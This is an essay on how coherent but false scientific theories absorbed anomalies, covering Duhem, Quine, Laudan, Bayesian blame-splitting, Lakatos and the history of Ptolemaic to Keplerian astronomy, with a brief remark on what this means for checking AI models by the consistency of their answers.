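# Coherent but false scientific theories, how they absorbed anomalies, and what this suggests for checking AI models

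## Why a failed prediction does not show which belief is wrong

A scientific theory is a set of claims about some part of the world from which people derive predictions. A theory is coherent if its claims support one another without contradiction, but a coherent theory can still be false. For well over a thousand years, astronomers placed the Earth at the centre of the planets' motions. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning released a substance they called phlogiston, and around 1800 many physicists held that heat was a fluid. These theories were consistent, and people did useful work with them. When observations did not fit, people managed for a long time to adjust the theories so that the conflict disappeared. A set of claims that fit together but are systematically false is called a coherent error.

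People who oversee AI models face the same question, because a model may correctly answer questions that they cannot. A judge without the correct answers can still check whether the model's answers agree with one another, and developers can train the model to give consistent answers. But this approach could miss errors when the false answers agree with one another.

A false theory will usually yield a false prediction sooner or later, but its failure shows only that something is wrong, and people can go on arguing about what.

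### Duhem's argument

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, set out the difficulty at the start of the twentieth century in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*. Call the central statement that a theory's defenders protect its core claim, H. Nobody can derive an observable prediction, O, from H alone. The derivation also needs auxiliary hypotheses, A: supporting assumptions about how the instruments work, which other bodies are nearby, or what state the system started in. The argument then runs:

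1. If H and A are both true, O will occur.
2. O does not occur.
3. So H and A are not both true.

If a hypothesis H implied an observation O by itself, the failure of O would refute H. When the prediction also depends on an auxiliary assumption A, the failure shows only that H and A are not both true, so a defender of H can reject A without contradiction. Real predictions rest on many auxiliaries, which leaves more ways to keep H. With one core claim and ten auxiliaries, there are 2,048 ways of marking the eleven statements true or false, and the failed prediction rules out only the one in which all eleven are true.

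An anomaly is an observation that conflicts with what H and A together predict. A repair is a change to A that removes the anomaly and keeps H.

*Le holisme de Duhem contre la thèse de Duhem-Quine* (Cabot, 2021) reconstructs Duhem's two reasons for thinking that physicists always need auxiliary assumptions to test a law. First, terms such as "force" and "atom" have definite consequences only within a system of laws, so a physicist who wants to deduce a particular fact from one law must assume others. Second, the fact he deduces is more precise than anything he can observe. He may deduce that some water is at 19.75°C, but he sees only a column of liquid in a thermometer, somewhere between the marks for 19.5 and 20. To infer the water's temperature from the column, he must assume further laws about the instrument, the water and temperature itself.

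Duhem's best-known example is an experiment that many physicists thought had settled whether light consists of particles or waves. The particle theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, and the wave theory implied the reverse. Léon Foucault built an apparatus to compare the speeds, and the result agreed with the wave theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Duhem answered that the result showed an error somewhere in the group of assumptions from which Newton's followers had derived their prediction, but not that the error was the assumption that light consists of particles. Physicists who cared enough could have built a particle optics that agreed with Foucault's result. Interpreting the result also required assumptions, since the observer saw only a greenish spot of light to the right of a whitish one,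 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*. Cabot adds the philosopher Carl Hempel's point that the experiment can count against light particles as Newton's theory describes them, but not as Einstein's does.

Duhem confined his argument to physics, but in 1951 the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended it to all knowledge. Quine thought that everything a person believes, from local geography to mathematics, forms a single web that meets experience only at its edges. Someone who believes that there are brick houses on Elm Street, and then sees none, may give up that belief, or he may conclude that he is on a different street, is wrong about what brick looks like, or is hallucinating. In principle he could even revise his logic. Quine concluded that a person can keep any belief "come what may" if he changes enough of the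 others. He thought some changes were more sensible than others, and that people prefer simple revisions that disturb as little of the web as possible. By 1990 he had also somewhat weakened his claim that people test the whole of science at once, and held instead that they test some sufficiently large cluster of claims.

The Duhem–Quine thesis holds that people can test hypotheses only in groups, so a failed prediction never by itself identifies the false one. Cabot objects to the name because, on his reading, Duhem's version leaves every hypothesis in physics open to falsification and Quine's does not, so the name joins two positions that contradict each other on the central point. Duhem trusted scientists' "good sense" to decide when to abandon a hypothesis, but this gives them little guidance. Astronomers who blamed an unseen planet for irregularities in the orbit of Uranus found Neptune,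 while those who gave the same explanation for Mercury searched for Vulcan, which does not exist.

### Which belief to revise, and which theory to choose

Underdetermination occurs when the available evidence does not settle what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two forms of it that Duhem and Quine tended to conflate. In holist underdetermination, which is the difficulty Duhem described, a person meets an anomaly and cannot tell from the evidence which of their beliefs to revise. In contrastive underdetermination, several theories account for the same observations, and the observations do not show which theory to choose.

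Curve fitting illustrates how easy it can be to find alternatives that fit the same data. Suppose three measurements lie at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). The line y = x passes through all of them. So does the curve y = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2), for every number c, because the added term is zero at each of the three points. At x = 3, the line gives 3 and the other curves give 3 + 6c. A fourth measurement there leaves only one value of c, but anyone can then add another term that is zero at all four points, which again gives infinitely many curves that fit.

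Scientific theories are seldom curves through points, so this proves little about actual science. Sometimes two theories make different predictions and are only temporarily hard to tell apart, because nobody has yet made the observation that would separate them. Bas van Fraassen, a philosopher of science, gave an example where the problem is permanent. Newton's mechanics yields the same predictions whether we assume that the whole universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, so no evidence could ever favour either assumption.

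For the history of false theories, the more pressing worry is alternatives that nobody has thought of. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill warned against calling a hypothesis probably true merely because it accounts for everything known. He wrote that there are probably a thousand other equally possible hypotheses which "our minds are unfitted to conceive". Duhem made a similar point about light. Disproving one of two contradictory theorems in geometry proves the other, but refuting the particle theory of light does not prove the wave theory, because light may be something else.

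A rival theory is a worked-out alternative that explains much of the same evidence from a different core claim. People who have no rival theory can easily mistake the best theory they have for the only one possible. Finding a rival and solving Duhem's problem are separate tasks, and completing one does not complete the other. A chemist who knew exactly which of his beliefs to blame for an anomaly would still not know whether a quite different theory fitted his data equally well.

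### Laudan's reply

Larry Laudan, an American philosopher of science, thought his colleagues had drawn far too much from these arguments. In *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990), he grants that any finite body of evidence follows from each of indefinitely many incompatible theories, so nobody can deduce a theory from data. But this doesn't mean that every theory can account for the data, let alone that all theories have equal support. He argues that those stronger conclusions require treating whatever is logically possible as if it were also reasonable.

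Quine claimed that one may hold on to any theory in the face of any evidence. This is true but uninteresting if "may" means that people are psychologically able to do so. It would be interesting if it meant that doing so is always rational, but Quine never argued for that. He would have had to examine the rules scientists use to choose between theories and show that they never settle the choice. On Laudan's reading, he examined only the rule that scientists should reject any theory with a known counterexample.

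Laudan also finds most of Quine's ways of saving a belief from contrary evidence unconvincing. Someone can save "there are brick houses on Elm Street" by deciding that "Elm Street" now refers to Oak Street, where the houses happen to be brick, but this keeps the words and changes the claim. He can also give up a law of logic or say he hallucinated, but Quine gave no reason to think that either response would be rational. Laudan takes adjusting the auxiliary assumptions more seriously, and he distinguishes two senses in which this might "reconcile" a theory with an anomaly. Dropping an auxiliary assumption A without replacing it makes the theory H logically compatible with the failure of the predicted observation O, but doesn't explain the failure. To explain it, a defender needs a replacement, A′, such that H and A′ together imply what observers actually saw. It is much easier to show that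 every theory can be made compatible with a failed prediction than to show that such a replacement exists for every theory.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a rejoinder on Quine's behalf. Laudan appeals to principles of good reasoning that go beyond deductive logic, but in Quine's picture those principles are themselves part of the web and open to revision, so appealing to them assumes what is in dispute. Some sociologists of science go further and hold that communities negotiate these principles too. The rejoinder seems right about the ultimate foundations of reasoning. It has much less force in an ordinary scientific dispute, where both sides accept most of the same principles and want to know whether a particular repair is any good. They need Laudan's distinction, although it does not give them a way to measure how reasonable a repair is.

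### Dividing the blame with probabilities

Probability theory supplies one such measure. A Bayesian assigns each belief a degree of confidence between 0 and 1 and uses Bayes's rule to revise it when evidence comes in. In Duhem's problem, the Bayesian divides the blame between H and A according to the confidence held in each beforehand.

The version that follows comes from Michael Strevens, a philosopher of science, in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001). The psychologist Gershman (2018), in *How to never be wrong*, took it over to explain why people's beliefs withstand so much contrary evidence. Suppose that H and A are independent, meaning that learning the truth about one would not change a person's confidence in the other. Suppose also that the anomaly bears on them only by showing that they are not both true. Then

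P(H | not both) = P(H)(1 − P(A)) / (1 − P(H)P(A)).

The numerator is the probability that H is true and A is false. The denominator is the total probability of the combinations that the anomaly does not rule out. With P(H) = 0.9 and P(A) = 0.6, the four combinations have the following probabilities.

| Combination | Before the anomaly | After the anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| H true, A true | 0.54 | 0 |
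| H true, A false | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| H false, A true | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| H false, A false | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The anomaly rules out the first combination, and dividing the probabilities of the other three by their total of 0.46 makes them add up to 1 again. Confidence in H falls from 0.9 to 0.78, and confidence in A falls from 0.6 to 0.13. Confidence in A falls further because the person trusted H more to begin with, not because he was dishonest or lazy.

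Each anomaly still lowers the probability of H. If a second and then a third anomaly arrive, each involving a new auxiliary with probability 0.6, the probability of H drops to 0.59 and then to 0.37. A person who started out 90% confident in the core claim now thinks it more likely false than true. Each anomaly multiplies the odds in favour of H by 1 − P(A), here 0.4, so the odds fall from 9 to 1 down to 3.6 to 1, then 1.44 to 1, and finally 0.58 to 1.

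How far an anomaly lowers confidence in H depends largely on how firmly the person believed the auxiliary. If the person had given A a probability of 0.95, one anomaly would have lowered the probability of H from 0.9 to 0.31. If every auxiliary had a probability of only 0.1, ten anomalies in a row would have lowered H only to 0.76. A defender of H who never had much confidence in his auxiliaries can keep giving them up while losing little confidence in H, though he also never had much reason to expect his predictions to come true.

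These results rest on disputable assumptions. Independence is doubtful where people believe an auxiliary largely because they believe the theory. Strevens's general formula allows for this by using the probability of A given H, and the more closely A depends on H, the more the probability of H falls when the pair fails. The results also need what Gershman calls the consistency assumption, which is less obvious: if H is true and A is false, some other auxiliary must make the anomaly practically certain. He derives it from two further assumptions, that only a few auxiliaries are plausible (sparsity) and that a plausible one predicts the data almost without exception (determinism). He argues that people do think this way. In one experiment he cites, four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred a hidden second cause that was blocking it. H is less protected if the consistency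 assumption is weakened. In the worked example, if the replacement auxiliaries gave the anomaly only an even chance while the falsity of H still made it certain, the probability of H would fall to 0.64 instead of 0.78.

The most vulnerable assumption is that the anomaly only rules out the pair. Gershman calls exceptions "probably rare", but the standard example in this literature is one, and the priors of 0.9 and 0.6 come from it. The philosopher Jon Dorling published the example in 1979, and *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (Mayo, 1996) sets out his numbers. H is the part of Newtonian theory from which astronomers calculated a slow change in the Moon's motion. A is the assumption that tidal friction is too weak to matter. The observed change did not match the calculation. Dorling supposes that a physicist would find this mismatch fifty times more likely if A were false than if A were true and Newton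 wrong, because the physicist knows of no plausible rival to Newton's theory that would predict it. Confidence in H then falls only from 0.9 to 0.897, while confidence in A falls from 0.6 to 0.003.

Nearly all of H's protection comes from the lack of a rival theory. If the physicist had a rival that made the mismatch as likely as a mistake about the tides would, Dorling's own calculation would give probabilities of 0.78 for H and 0.13 for A, the same as Strevens's formula.

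Mayo objects that the calculation reconstructs a verdict scientists had already reached and gives no grounds for it, though she does not dispute the arithmetic. If H and A are exchanged in Dorling's assumptions, the same calculation blames Newton's theory instead of the assumption about the tides. The result therefore depends on whether the starting probabilities are right, which is Duhem's problem again. She also doubts the starting probability of 0.9 for Newton's theory, because it leaves only 0.1 for all the alternatives combined, including those nobody has yet proposed. Strevens thinks the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who hold that the problem has no solution, and he offers his own version as one that does not.

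Mayo would have scientists test the auxiliary assumption A directly. On her account, an anomaly counts against the hypothesis H only once A has passed a severe test, meaning one that would probably have exposed an error in A if there were one. Until then, the right conclusion may be that nobody knows which is wrong. This approach is closer to what working scientists do, and it avoids the made-up numbers. But it requires testing A separately from H, and where nobody can do that, the source of the anomaly remains unknown.

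Even if we accept the Bayesian analysis, looking for bad reasoning may not reveal a coherent error. In *Bayesian Belief Protection*, Poth and Dolega (2022) apply the analysis to conspiracy theories. They argue that a believer who protects a central conviction by discarding one weakly held auxiliary belief after another may be updating exactly as Bayes's rule requires. They suggest that if such a person is irrational, it is because his beliefs fail, over the long run, to settle into a stable and well-confirmed network.

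### Lakatos's test for a series of repairs

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos also judged theories by how they develop over time. In Gershman's summary, he held that a scientific theory has a "hard core" of central theses, which its defenders shield from refutation with a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses. Lakatos did not object to this, but he judged the repairs by whether they led to novel predictions, meaning predictions of things nobody had used in building or adjusting the theory. A series of repairs is progressive if it yields novel predictions and observations confirm some of them. It is degenerating if it only accommodates data already collected. A repair that yields no new, independently testable prediction is ad hoc.

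Novelty matters because a defender who chooses A′ to fit an anomaly can fit it whether or not H is true. The fit is therefore weak evidence for H. A prediction about data he did not use to choose A′ could have failed, so its success is stronger evidence.

The ether provides an example. Late nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a medium of that name which fills all of space. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley reported experiments that seemed to contradict this, and George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz replied that the ether has electrical effects of exactly the size needed to produce the Michelson–Morley results. Karl Popper, the philosopher who made falsification central to science, dismissed the reply because it "merely served to restore agreement between theory and experiment". An unseen planet with a calculated position is a different sort of repair, since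 an observer can point a telescope at the place and find nothing there. (Gershman calls both of them ad hoc, because he uses the term for any unconfirmed auxiliary that someone introduces to absorb an anomaly. In his Bayesian analysis the label marks only a low prior probability and a good fit to the data.)

Lakatos's test is weaker than it may look. He conceded, as Mayo notes, that people can defend any hard core progressively, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his suggestion that a theory's success depends greatly on its advocates' talent, resolve and resources. A confirmed novel prediction does not prove the core claim either, since astronomers found Neptune using a theory of gravity that physicists later replaced. The test also takes time, because when someone proposes a hidden planet, nobody can say whether the repair is progressive until observers have looked for the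 planet.

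## Ptolemaic astronomy

Claudius Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century, set out his theory of the heavens in a book that later readers called the *Almagest*. In his theory, the Earth rests at the centre and the Sun, the Moon and the planets move around it. Astronomers from Castile to Persia used it to compute planetary positions for some fourteen centuries. The theory has a separate model for each planet. The model for Mars is a useful example because the planet's motion is unusually irregular and eventually led the German astronomer Johannes Kepler to a better theory.

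### Four devices for one planet

Mars drifts eastward through the stars and circles the zodiac in 687 days on average. A point C reproduces this average drift if it moves at constant speed around the deferent, a large circle centred on the Earth.

Mars itself moves less steadily than C. About every 780 days it slows down, stops, moves westward for some weeks, which is called retrograde motion, then stops again and resumes its eastward course. Ptolemy accounted for this by placing Mars on a smaller circle, the epicycle, centred on C. Mars goes round the epicycle in the same direction as C goes round the deferent, so the two motions add up when Mars is on the outer side of the epicycle and oppose each other when it is on the inner side. On the inner side the epicycle's motion is faster, so Mars appears to go backwards. Mars is also nearest to the Earth then, which fits the fact that it is brightest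 while retrograde.

The backward loops are unevenly spaced around the zodiac because Mars crosses one side of the sky faster than the other. Ptolemy therefore made the deferent eccentric, placing its centre, O, some distance from the Earth. C then appears to move faster where the deferent is closest to the Earth and slower on the far side.

An eccentric circle alone cannot match both C's changing speed and its changing distance from the Earth. If O is far enough from the Earth to account for the speed, C's distance varies about twice as much as it should, as Fitzpatrick (2010) shows for the equivalent orbit around the Sun. The epicycle and the backward loops would then look too large on one side of the sky and too small on the other. Ptolemy placed O only half as far from the Earth and added a third point, the equant, the same distance beyond O. C turns through equal angles in equal times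 around the equant, so it actually speeds up on the side nearer the Earth and slows down on the far side. *Muḥyī al-Dīn al-Maghribī's Measurements of Mars at the Maragha Observatory* (Mozaffari, 2018) gives the full model. On Ptolemy's scale, where the deferent has a radius of 60, O lies 6 units from the Earth and the equant 12.

To find Mars on a given night, an astronomer calculated from the elapsed days how far the centre of Mars's epicycle had turned about the equant. He then applied one correction to get the centre's direction as seen from the Earth, and another for Mars's place on the epicycle.

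### Why the predictions were good

Mars and the Earth both orbit the Sun. The route from the Earth to Mars can be split into two steps, one from the Earth to the Sun and one from the Sun to Mars. Taking these steps in the opposite order, with the same lengths and directions, leads to the same place. Ptolemy's model in effect takes the Sun-to-Mars step first, as the deferent, and the Earth-to-Sun step second, as the epicycle. The deferent therefore had to imitate Mars's true orbit, which is an ellipse with the Sun off-centre.

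It does this remarkably well. Let e be the eccentricity, which is the Sun's distance from the centre of the ellipse divided by half the ellipse's length. Let M be the angle Mars would have covered since its closest approach to the Sun if it moved steadily, and T the angle it has actually covered, as seen from the Sun. (Astronomers call T the "true anomaly", an older sense of the word that has nothing to do with failed predictions.) For a small e, the expansion in *Kepler's Equation* begins

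T = M + 2e sin M + (5/4)e² sin 2M.

For a circle with an equant, Fitzpatrick gives

T = M + 2e sin M + e² sin 2M.

The largest correction, 2e sin M, is the same in both. For Mars, with e about 0.0934, it reaches 10.7 degrees. The two differ by (1/4)e² sin 2M, which is greatest when M is an odd multiple of 45 degrees. For Mars, that maximum is 0.0022 radians, or about 7.5 arcminutes. An arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree, and the full Moon is about 31 arcminutes wide.

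A short calculation shows where the difference comes from. Take a circle of radius 1, with the Sun at a distance s from its centre and the equant on the other side of the centre, so that the Sun and the equant are 2e apart. The sine rule, applied to the triangle formed by the Sun, the equant and the planet, gives sin(T − M) = 2e sin M / r. Here r is the planet's distance from the Sun, which is roughly 1 − s cos M. To second order, then,

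T = M + 2e sin M + e·s·sin 2M.

Changing s alters only the last term, but also changes how far the planet gets from the Sun. The table compares three choices of s with the true orbit of Mars.

| Circle | Sun to centre (s) | Centre to equant | Largest error in direction | Error in greatest and least distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eccentric without equant | 2e | 0 | about 22 arcminutes | 9.3% of the radius |
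| Equant, equal spacing | e | e | about 7.5 arcminutes | none |
| Equant, spacing of 5 to 3 | 1.25e | 0.75e | none at this order | 2.3% of the radius |

When Kepler tried to fit circles to the orbit of Mars, he had to choose between accurate directions and accurate distances. *From Kepler to Ptolemy 26* (Diagonal Argument, 2026), a post in a blog series on the history of astronomy, explains why. Spacing the points 5 to 3 gives excellent directions throughout the orbit but the wrong distances. Equal spacing gives the right distances at the two ends of the orbit but the wrong directions. The calculation gives an error of 7.5 arcminutes, essentially the same as the eight-arcminute error that led Kepler to reject his circles.

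Kepler could reject these systems only because he had the observations of Tycho Brahe, a Danish nobleman who built large, stable instruments and watched the planets regularly for decades. In *The Copernican Revolution*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn says Tycho's planetary positions were accurate to about 4 arcminutes, more than twice as accurate as those of the best observers of antiquity. Kuhn adds that most of the systems Kepler discarded would have satisfied every earlier mathematical astronomer. Fitzpatrick notes that if Tycho's data had been slightly worse, or the orbit of Mars slightly rounder, Kepler "might well have settled" for a perfected version of the *Almagest*.

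The 7.5 arcminutes are an error in direction as seen from the Sun. When Mars is close to the Earth, the same error looks about three times larger from Earth. Astronomers who used Ptolemy's theory were often wrong by far more than this, by as much as five degrees for Mars. The use of circles with equants accounts for only a small part of that error. The rest came from the numbers they put into the model and from the epicycle, which has no eccentricity or equant of its own.

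### Did astronomers keep adding epicycles?

In a popular story, medieval astronomers answered each failed prediction by adding another epicycle, until the system became too complicated to sustain. This would be a clear example of a degenerating series of repairs. Kuhn told a version of the story in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). He called the state of Ptolemaic astronomy before Copernicus a "scandal", and thought that anyone who surveyed the field could have seen its complexity growing far faster than its accuracy. An article in the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* went further and claimed that each planet had forty to sixty epicycles by the thirteenth century.

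In *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, the historian of astronomy Owen Gingerich (1975) looked for evidence that later astronomers had added epicycles to Ptolemy's theory and found none. He recomputed the Alfonsine Tables, which were compiled in thirteenth-century Castile and became standard in Europe. For each outer planet he found one eccentric deferent, one equant and one epicycle, with almost all of Ptolemy's numbers unchanged. He then used the tables to calculate daily planetary positions for three centuries and compared them with those published by Johannes Stoeffler, the most successful maker of such lists around 1500. The two agreed so closely that Gingerich concluded Stoeffler had used plain Ptolemaic theory, though he would have had every reason to use a better scheme with more epicycles if one had existed.

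Ptolemy's system was not clearly more complicated than the Sun-centred one that replaced it. Nicolaus Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre in *On the Revolutions of the Heavenly Spheres* (1543), still used combinations of circles. Counting only the circles needed for motion along the zodiac, Gingerich gets 18 for Copernicus and 15 for Ptolemy. According to *A Modern Almagest*, Fitzpatrick's reworking of Ptolemy's book, a slightly corrected Ptolemaic model with ten circles would be accurate enough for naked-eye astronomy.

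Griffiths, in *Was There a Crisis Before the Copernican Revolution?* (1988), thinks Gingerich's arguments are largely beside the point, because some show only that Copernicus's system worked no better than Ptolemy's and others rely on definitions of complexity that are not Kuhn's. The first objection is fair. A new theory can fail to solve the problem that prompted it, so the poor performance of Copernicus's tables doesn't show that earlier astronomers were content with theirs, and some had reason to be dissatisfied. Gingerich himself reports, in Counterbalance's *Two Mythological Arguments*, that Copernicus knew in 1503 that Saturn was a degree and a half ahead of the tables and Mars two degrees behind, though he also points out that Copernicus never gave inaccuracy as a reason for his theory. But Kuhn claimed that the complexity was growing. The recomputed tables are direct evidence against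 this, and nobody has found the accumulation of epicycles that it would imply.

Many astronomers instead remeasured the model's parameters. Gingerich writes of an almost complete absence of recorded observations before 1450, but this can be true of Latin Europe at most. Muḥyī al-Dīn al-Maghribī ran a systematic programme of observations from 1262 to 1274 at Maragha, in north-western Iran. Mozaffari reports that he used four observations of Mars to derive new values for the epicycle radius, the direction of the line through the Earth and the equant, and the average speed, and that he confirmed Ptolemy's eccentricity. For the average speed, he compared one of his own positions for Mars with one that Ptolemy had obtained more than 1,100 years earlier. Over such a long interval, even a sizeable error in either position would hardly affect the result.

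These repairs improved the predictions. Jupiter and Saturn met three times in 1305 and 1306. The observatory's official tables, which used none of al-Maghribī's new planetary values, could predict only the first meeting. His own theory predicted all three, although he had died more than twenty years earlier. By Lakatos's standard, this was a novel prediction that came true. But it was only weak evidence for a resting Earth, because better values for the planets' speeds would have improved a Sun-centred theory in the same way.

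Some astronomers proposed more complicated arrangements of circles for theoretical reasons rather than to make predictions more accurate. *Almagest* models with an equant break the old rule that heavenly bodies move steadily around the centres of their circles. *A Brief Introduction to Ancient Planetary Models* describes several Arabic models as corrections of what people at the time saw as theoretical shortcomings. Copernicus also objected to the equant.

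### Two sets of tables and the sky

Tycho compared the predictions of the Ptolemaic and Copernican systems with his observations for most of his life. He made his first recorded comparison on 1 May 1564, when he was seventeen. An article in the review Inference reproduces it from his notebooks. He took the Copernican prediction from the tables of Johannes Stadius and the Ptolemaic one from those of Giovanni Battista Carello, which derived from the Alfonsine Tables.

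| Planet | Error of the Copernican table | Error of the Ptolemaic table | Closer to the sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venus | 2°6′ | 0°57′ | Ptolemaic |
| Mars | 1°8′ | 2°40′ | Copernican |
| Jupiter | 1°30′ | 2°10′ | Copernican |
| Saturn | 2°24′ | 0°7′ | Ptolemaic |

(The article prints the Copernican error for Venus as 3°6′, but the positions it lists are 2°6′ apart.)

Each system was more accurate for two planets, so a defender of either could have cited only the two that favoured it. The later comparisons were less even. Of the 301 that Tycho recorded up to 1601 for positions along the zodiac, Copernicus's system was closer in 172 and Ptolemy's in 122, with seven ties. Copernicus's was closer in 116 of the 148 for Mars, Jupiter and Saturn, and Ptolemy's in 54 of the 73 for the Sun. Ptolemy's was also closer in 84 of 132 comparisons of how far north or south of the Sun's path the three outer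 planets appeared.

The *Inference* article concludes that astronomers had a good, purely observational reason to adopt the Copernican theory, but this seems too strong. Many of the comparisons come from consecutive nights, and a table that was wrong one night was bound to be wrong in much the same way the next. The 59 comparisons for Mars include 16 from 1591 and 15 from 1593. The comparisons also test the numbers in the tables together with the arrangement of the planets. The Copernican tables had newer numbers, which could explain an advantage in accuracy. In August 1593 both sets of tables misplaced Mars by about four to five degrees, in opposite directions. Gingerich likewise finds maximum errors of about the same size before and after Copernicus.

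The geometry also gave reason to expect little improvement. Copernicus replaced the equant with an additional small circle, and Fitzpatrick shows that the largest error in a planet's direction from the Sun is (1/4)e² in both models. Copernicus's model is slightly less accurate for distances. Putting the Sun in the middle did not by itself improve predictions, so their accuracy could not show whether the Earth moved.

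### The Sun in every planet's model

A different kind of evidence had been available since Ptolemy's time, because the Sun's average motion appears in his model of each planet. C, the centre of Mars's epicycle, moves round the deferent at an average of 0.524 degrees a day, and Mars turns on the epicycle at 0.462 degrees a day relative to the line from the equant to C. These speeds add up to 0.986 degrees a day, the Sun's average motion. Jupiter's speeds, 0.083 and 0.903, add up to the same figure, as do Saturn's. As a result, the line from C to an outer planet always points in the same direction as the line from the Earth to the average position of the Sun. For Venus and Mercury, C itself moves round the deferent at the Sun's average speed.

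Ptolemy knew this and built it into his models, but nothing in his theory required it. If Mars had turned on its epicycle at some other speed, he could have used that speed and kept the rest. His theory also did not require Mars, Jupiter and Saturn to go backwards only when opposite the Sun in the sky, a fact that Counterbalance describes as a completely unexplained detail in his system.

If the Earth moves, the coincidence disappears, because the shared solar motion is our own. An outer planet appears to go backwards when the Earth overtakes it, which can happen only when the Earth is between the planet and the Sun. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 25* (2026) puts it well: the Earth's orbit is disguised as the epicycles of the outer planets and the deferent of Venus. (Mercury's model is a special case.)

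The Copernican arrangement also fixes the relative sizes of the orbits. In Ptolemy's system, only the ratio of a planet's epicycle to its own deferent affects predictions, so an astronomer can enlarge or shrink the whole model of Mars without changing that of Jupiter. If every outer planet's epicycle is really the Earth's orbit, the epicycles must all be the same size, which fixes the relative sizes of the deferents. Al-Maghribī's radius for the epicycle of Mars was about 39.6, with a deferent of 60. If that epicycle is the Earth's orbit, the orbit of Mars is 1.51 times as large as the Earth's, within one per cent of the modern value of 1.52, though al-Maghribī did not interpret his result as a relative distance.

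When Copernicus arranged the planets by size of orbit, the fastest turned out to be nearest the Sun and the slowest farthest away. In his preface he compared his predecessors' work to a figure assembled from well-drawn hands, feet and heads that belong to different bodies. Gingerich thinks this aesthetic complaint was Copernicus's real motive, and adds that any crisis it responded to had existed since AD 150.

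The solar motion that recurred in Ptolemy's planetary models conflicted with none of their predictions, so it was not an anomaly. An astronomer who checked the models for consistency, or compared them with observed planetary positions, would not have found it to be a fault. It counted against the theory only once a rival theory explained it, and even then astronomers could reasonably disagree about how much weight to give it.

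### The phases of Venus

Until 1609, astronomers had little to test these theories against except the planets' observed positions in the sky. That year the Italian scientist Galileo Galilei first pointed a telescope at the sky, and in late 1610 he found that Venus has phases like the Moon's.

Venus shines by reflected sunlight, so how much of its lit side we see depends on the angle at Venus between the directions of the Sun and the Earth. We see a full disc when the angle is close to zero, half a disc at 90 degrees, and only the dark side at 180 degrees. By Thales's theorem, the angle is 90 degrees when Venus is on the circle whose diameter is the line from the Earth to the Sun. The angle is greater when Venus is inside this circle and smaller when it is outside.

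Ptolemy placed Venus closer to the Earth than the Sun is. In his model, the centre of Venus's epicycle stays on or very near the line from the Earth to the Sun, which explains why we never see Venus far from the Sun. Because the whole epicycle lies between the Earth and the Sun, Venus should never appear more than half lit, and it should go dark at both the near and the far end of its epicycle. If Ptolemy had placed the whole epicycle beyond the Sun, Venus would always have appeared more than half lit.

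Galileo saw Venus change from a small, nearly full disc to a half disc, and then to a large, thin crescent. We would expect this if Venus circles the Sun, because it would sometimes be closer to Earth than the Sun is and sometimes farther away. It would also look about six times wider at its closest than at its farthest.

The observation ruled out Ptolemy's arrangement but not a stationary Earth. Since the size of each model was arbitrary, an astronomer could enlarge the model of Venus until the centre of its epicycle coincided with the Sun. The predicted directions would stay the same, and Venus would show the phases Galileo saw. This repair gives up the assumption that Venus is always closer to Earth than the Sun is, but keeps the core claim that the Earth is at rest.

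Tycho had already worked out a complete system of this kind in the 1580s. In it the Sun and the Moon go round a stationary Earth, and the five planets go round the Sun. Kuhn uses an imaginary clockwork to explain why this system is equivalent to the Copernican one. One arm carries the Sun around the Earth, and a second arm, attached to the Sun, carries Mars around the Sun. If someone picks up the running mechanism and holds the Sun fixed instead of the Earth, the Earth now circles the Sun. The arms keep their lengths and speeds, so the distances and directions between the three bodies are the same at every moment as they were before. Observations of the planets' relative positions or of the phases of Venus therefore cannot distinguish the two systems.

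The only remaining difference concerns the stars. If the Earth moves, nearby stars should appear to shift over the year, an effect called parallax. Tycho looked for it with his best instruments and found none. A Copernican could reply that the stars are too far away for the shift to be noticeable, but by Tycho's reckoning they would have to be 700 times farther from Saturn than Saturn is from the Sun. He could not believe there was so much empty space, so he concluded that the Earth does not move.

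According to Kuhn, almost all the more learned Ptolemaic astronomers of the seventeenth century retreated to Tycho's system. In that system, most of the planets moved around a point far from the centre of the universe, and the path of Mars crossed that of the Sun, so solid crystal spheres could no longer carry the planets. Tycho also had independent evidence against the spheres. The comets he observed from 1577 onwards showed no measurable parallax between different places on the Earth, so they had to be farther away than the Moon. Astronomers who adopted his system gave up much of the old cosmology but kept the Earth at rest.

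### Kepler's ellipses and tables

Kepler worked on the orbit of Mars for most of a decade and published the result in 1609. Unlike Tycho, he was convinced that the Earth is a planet, and this affected how he used the data. Copernicus had still given the Earth some special roles, such as making the planes of all the orbits meet at the centre of the Earth's orbit. Kepler made them meet at the Sun, which accounted much better for the planets' movements north and south. He also gave the Earth's orbit an equant and put the orbit's centre halfway between the equant and the Sun, which halved the eccentricity that astronomers had assigned to it. This change mattered for Mars too, because an error in the Earth's position leads astronomers to misinterpret every observation made from it.

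After trying many combinations of circles and several ovals without success, Kepler found that Mars moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The same two laws worked for the other planets. They replaced the eccentrics, equants and epicycles, and Kuhn writes that predictions were now as accurate as the observations for the first time. Kepler's *Rudolphine Tables* (1627) were clearly better than all earlier tables. In 1631 the French astronomer Pierre Gassendi saw Mercury cross the face of the Sun on the day Kepler had calculated.

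Kepler relied on theory as well as data. To derive the shape of an orbit, he needed a rule for the planet's speed, and he took his first one from a theory that the Sun pushes the planets round with rays that weaken with distance. Later astronomers discarded the theory, and the rule was not quite right. He also believed for most of his life that God had spaced the six known planets so that the five regular solids, such as the cube and the tetrahedron, would fit between their spheres. This neatly accounted for both the number of planets and their distances, but it was false. Kuhn sees the same attitude in the laws of Kepler's that we keep and in those we have discarded.

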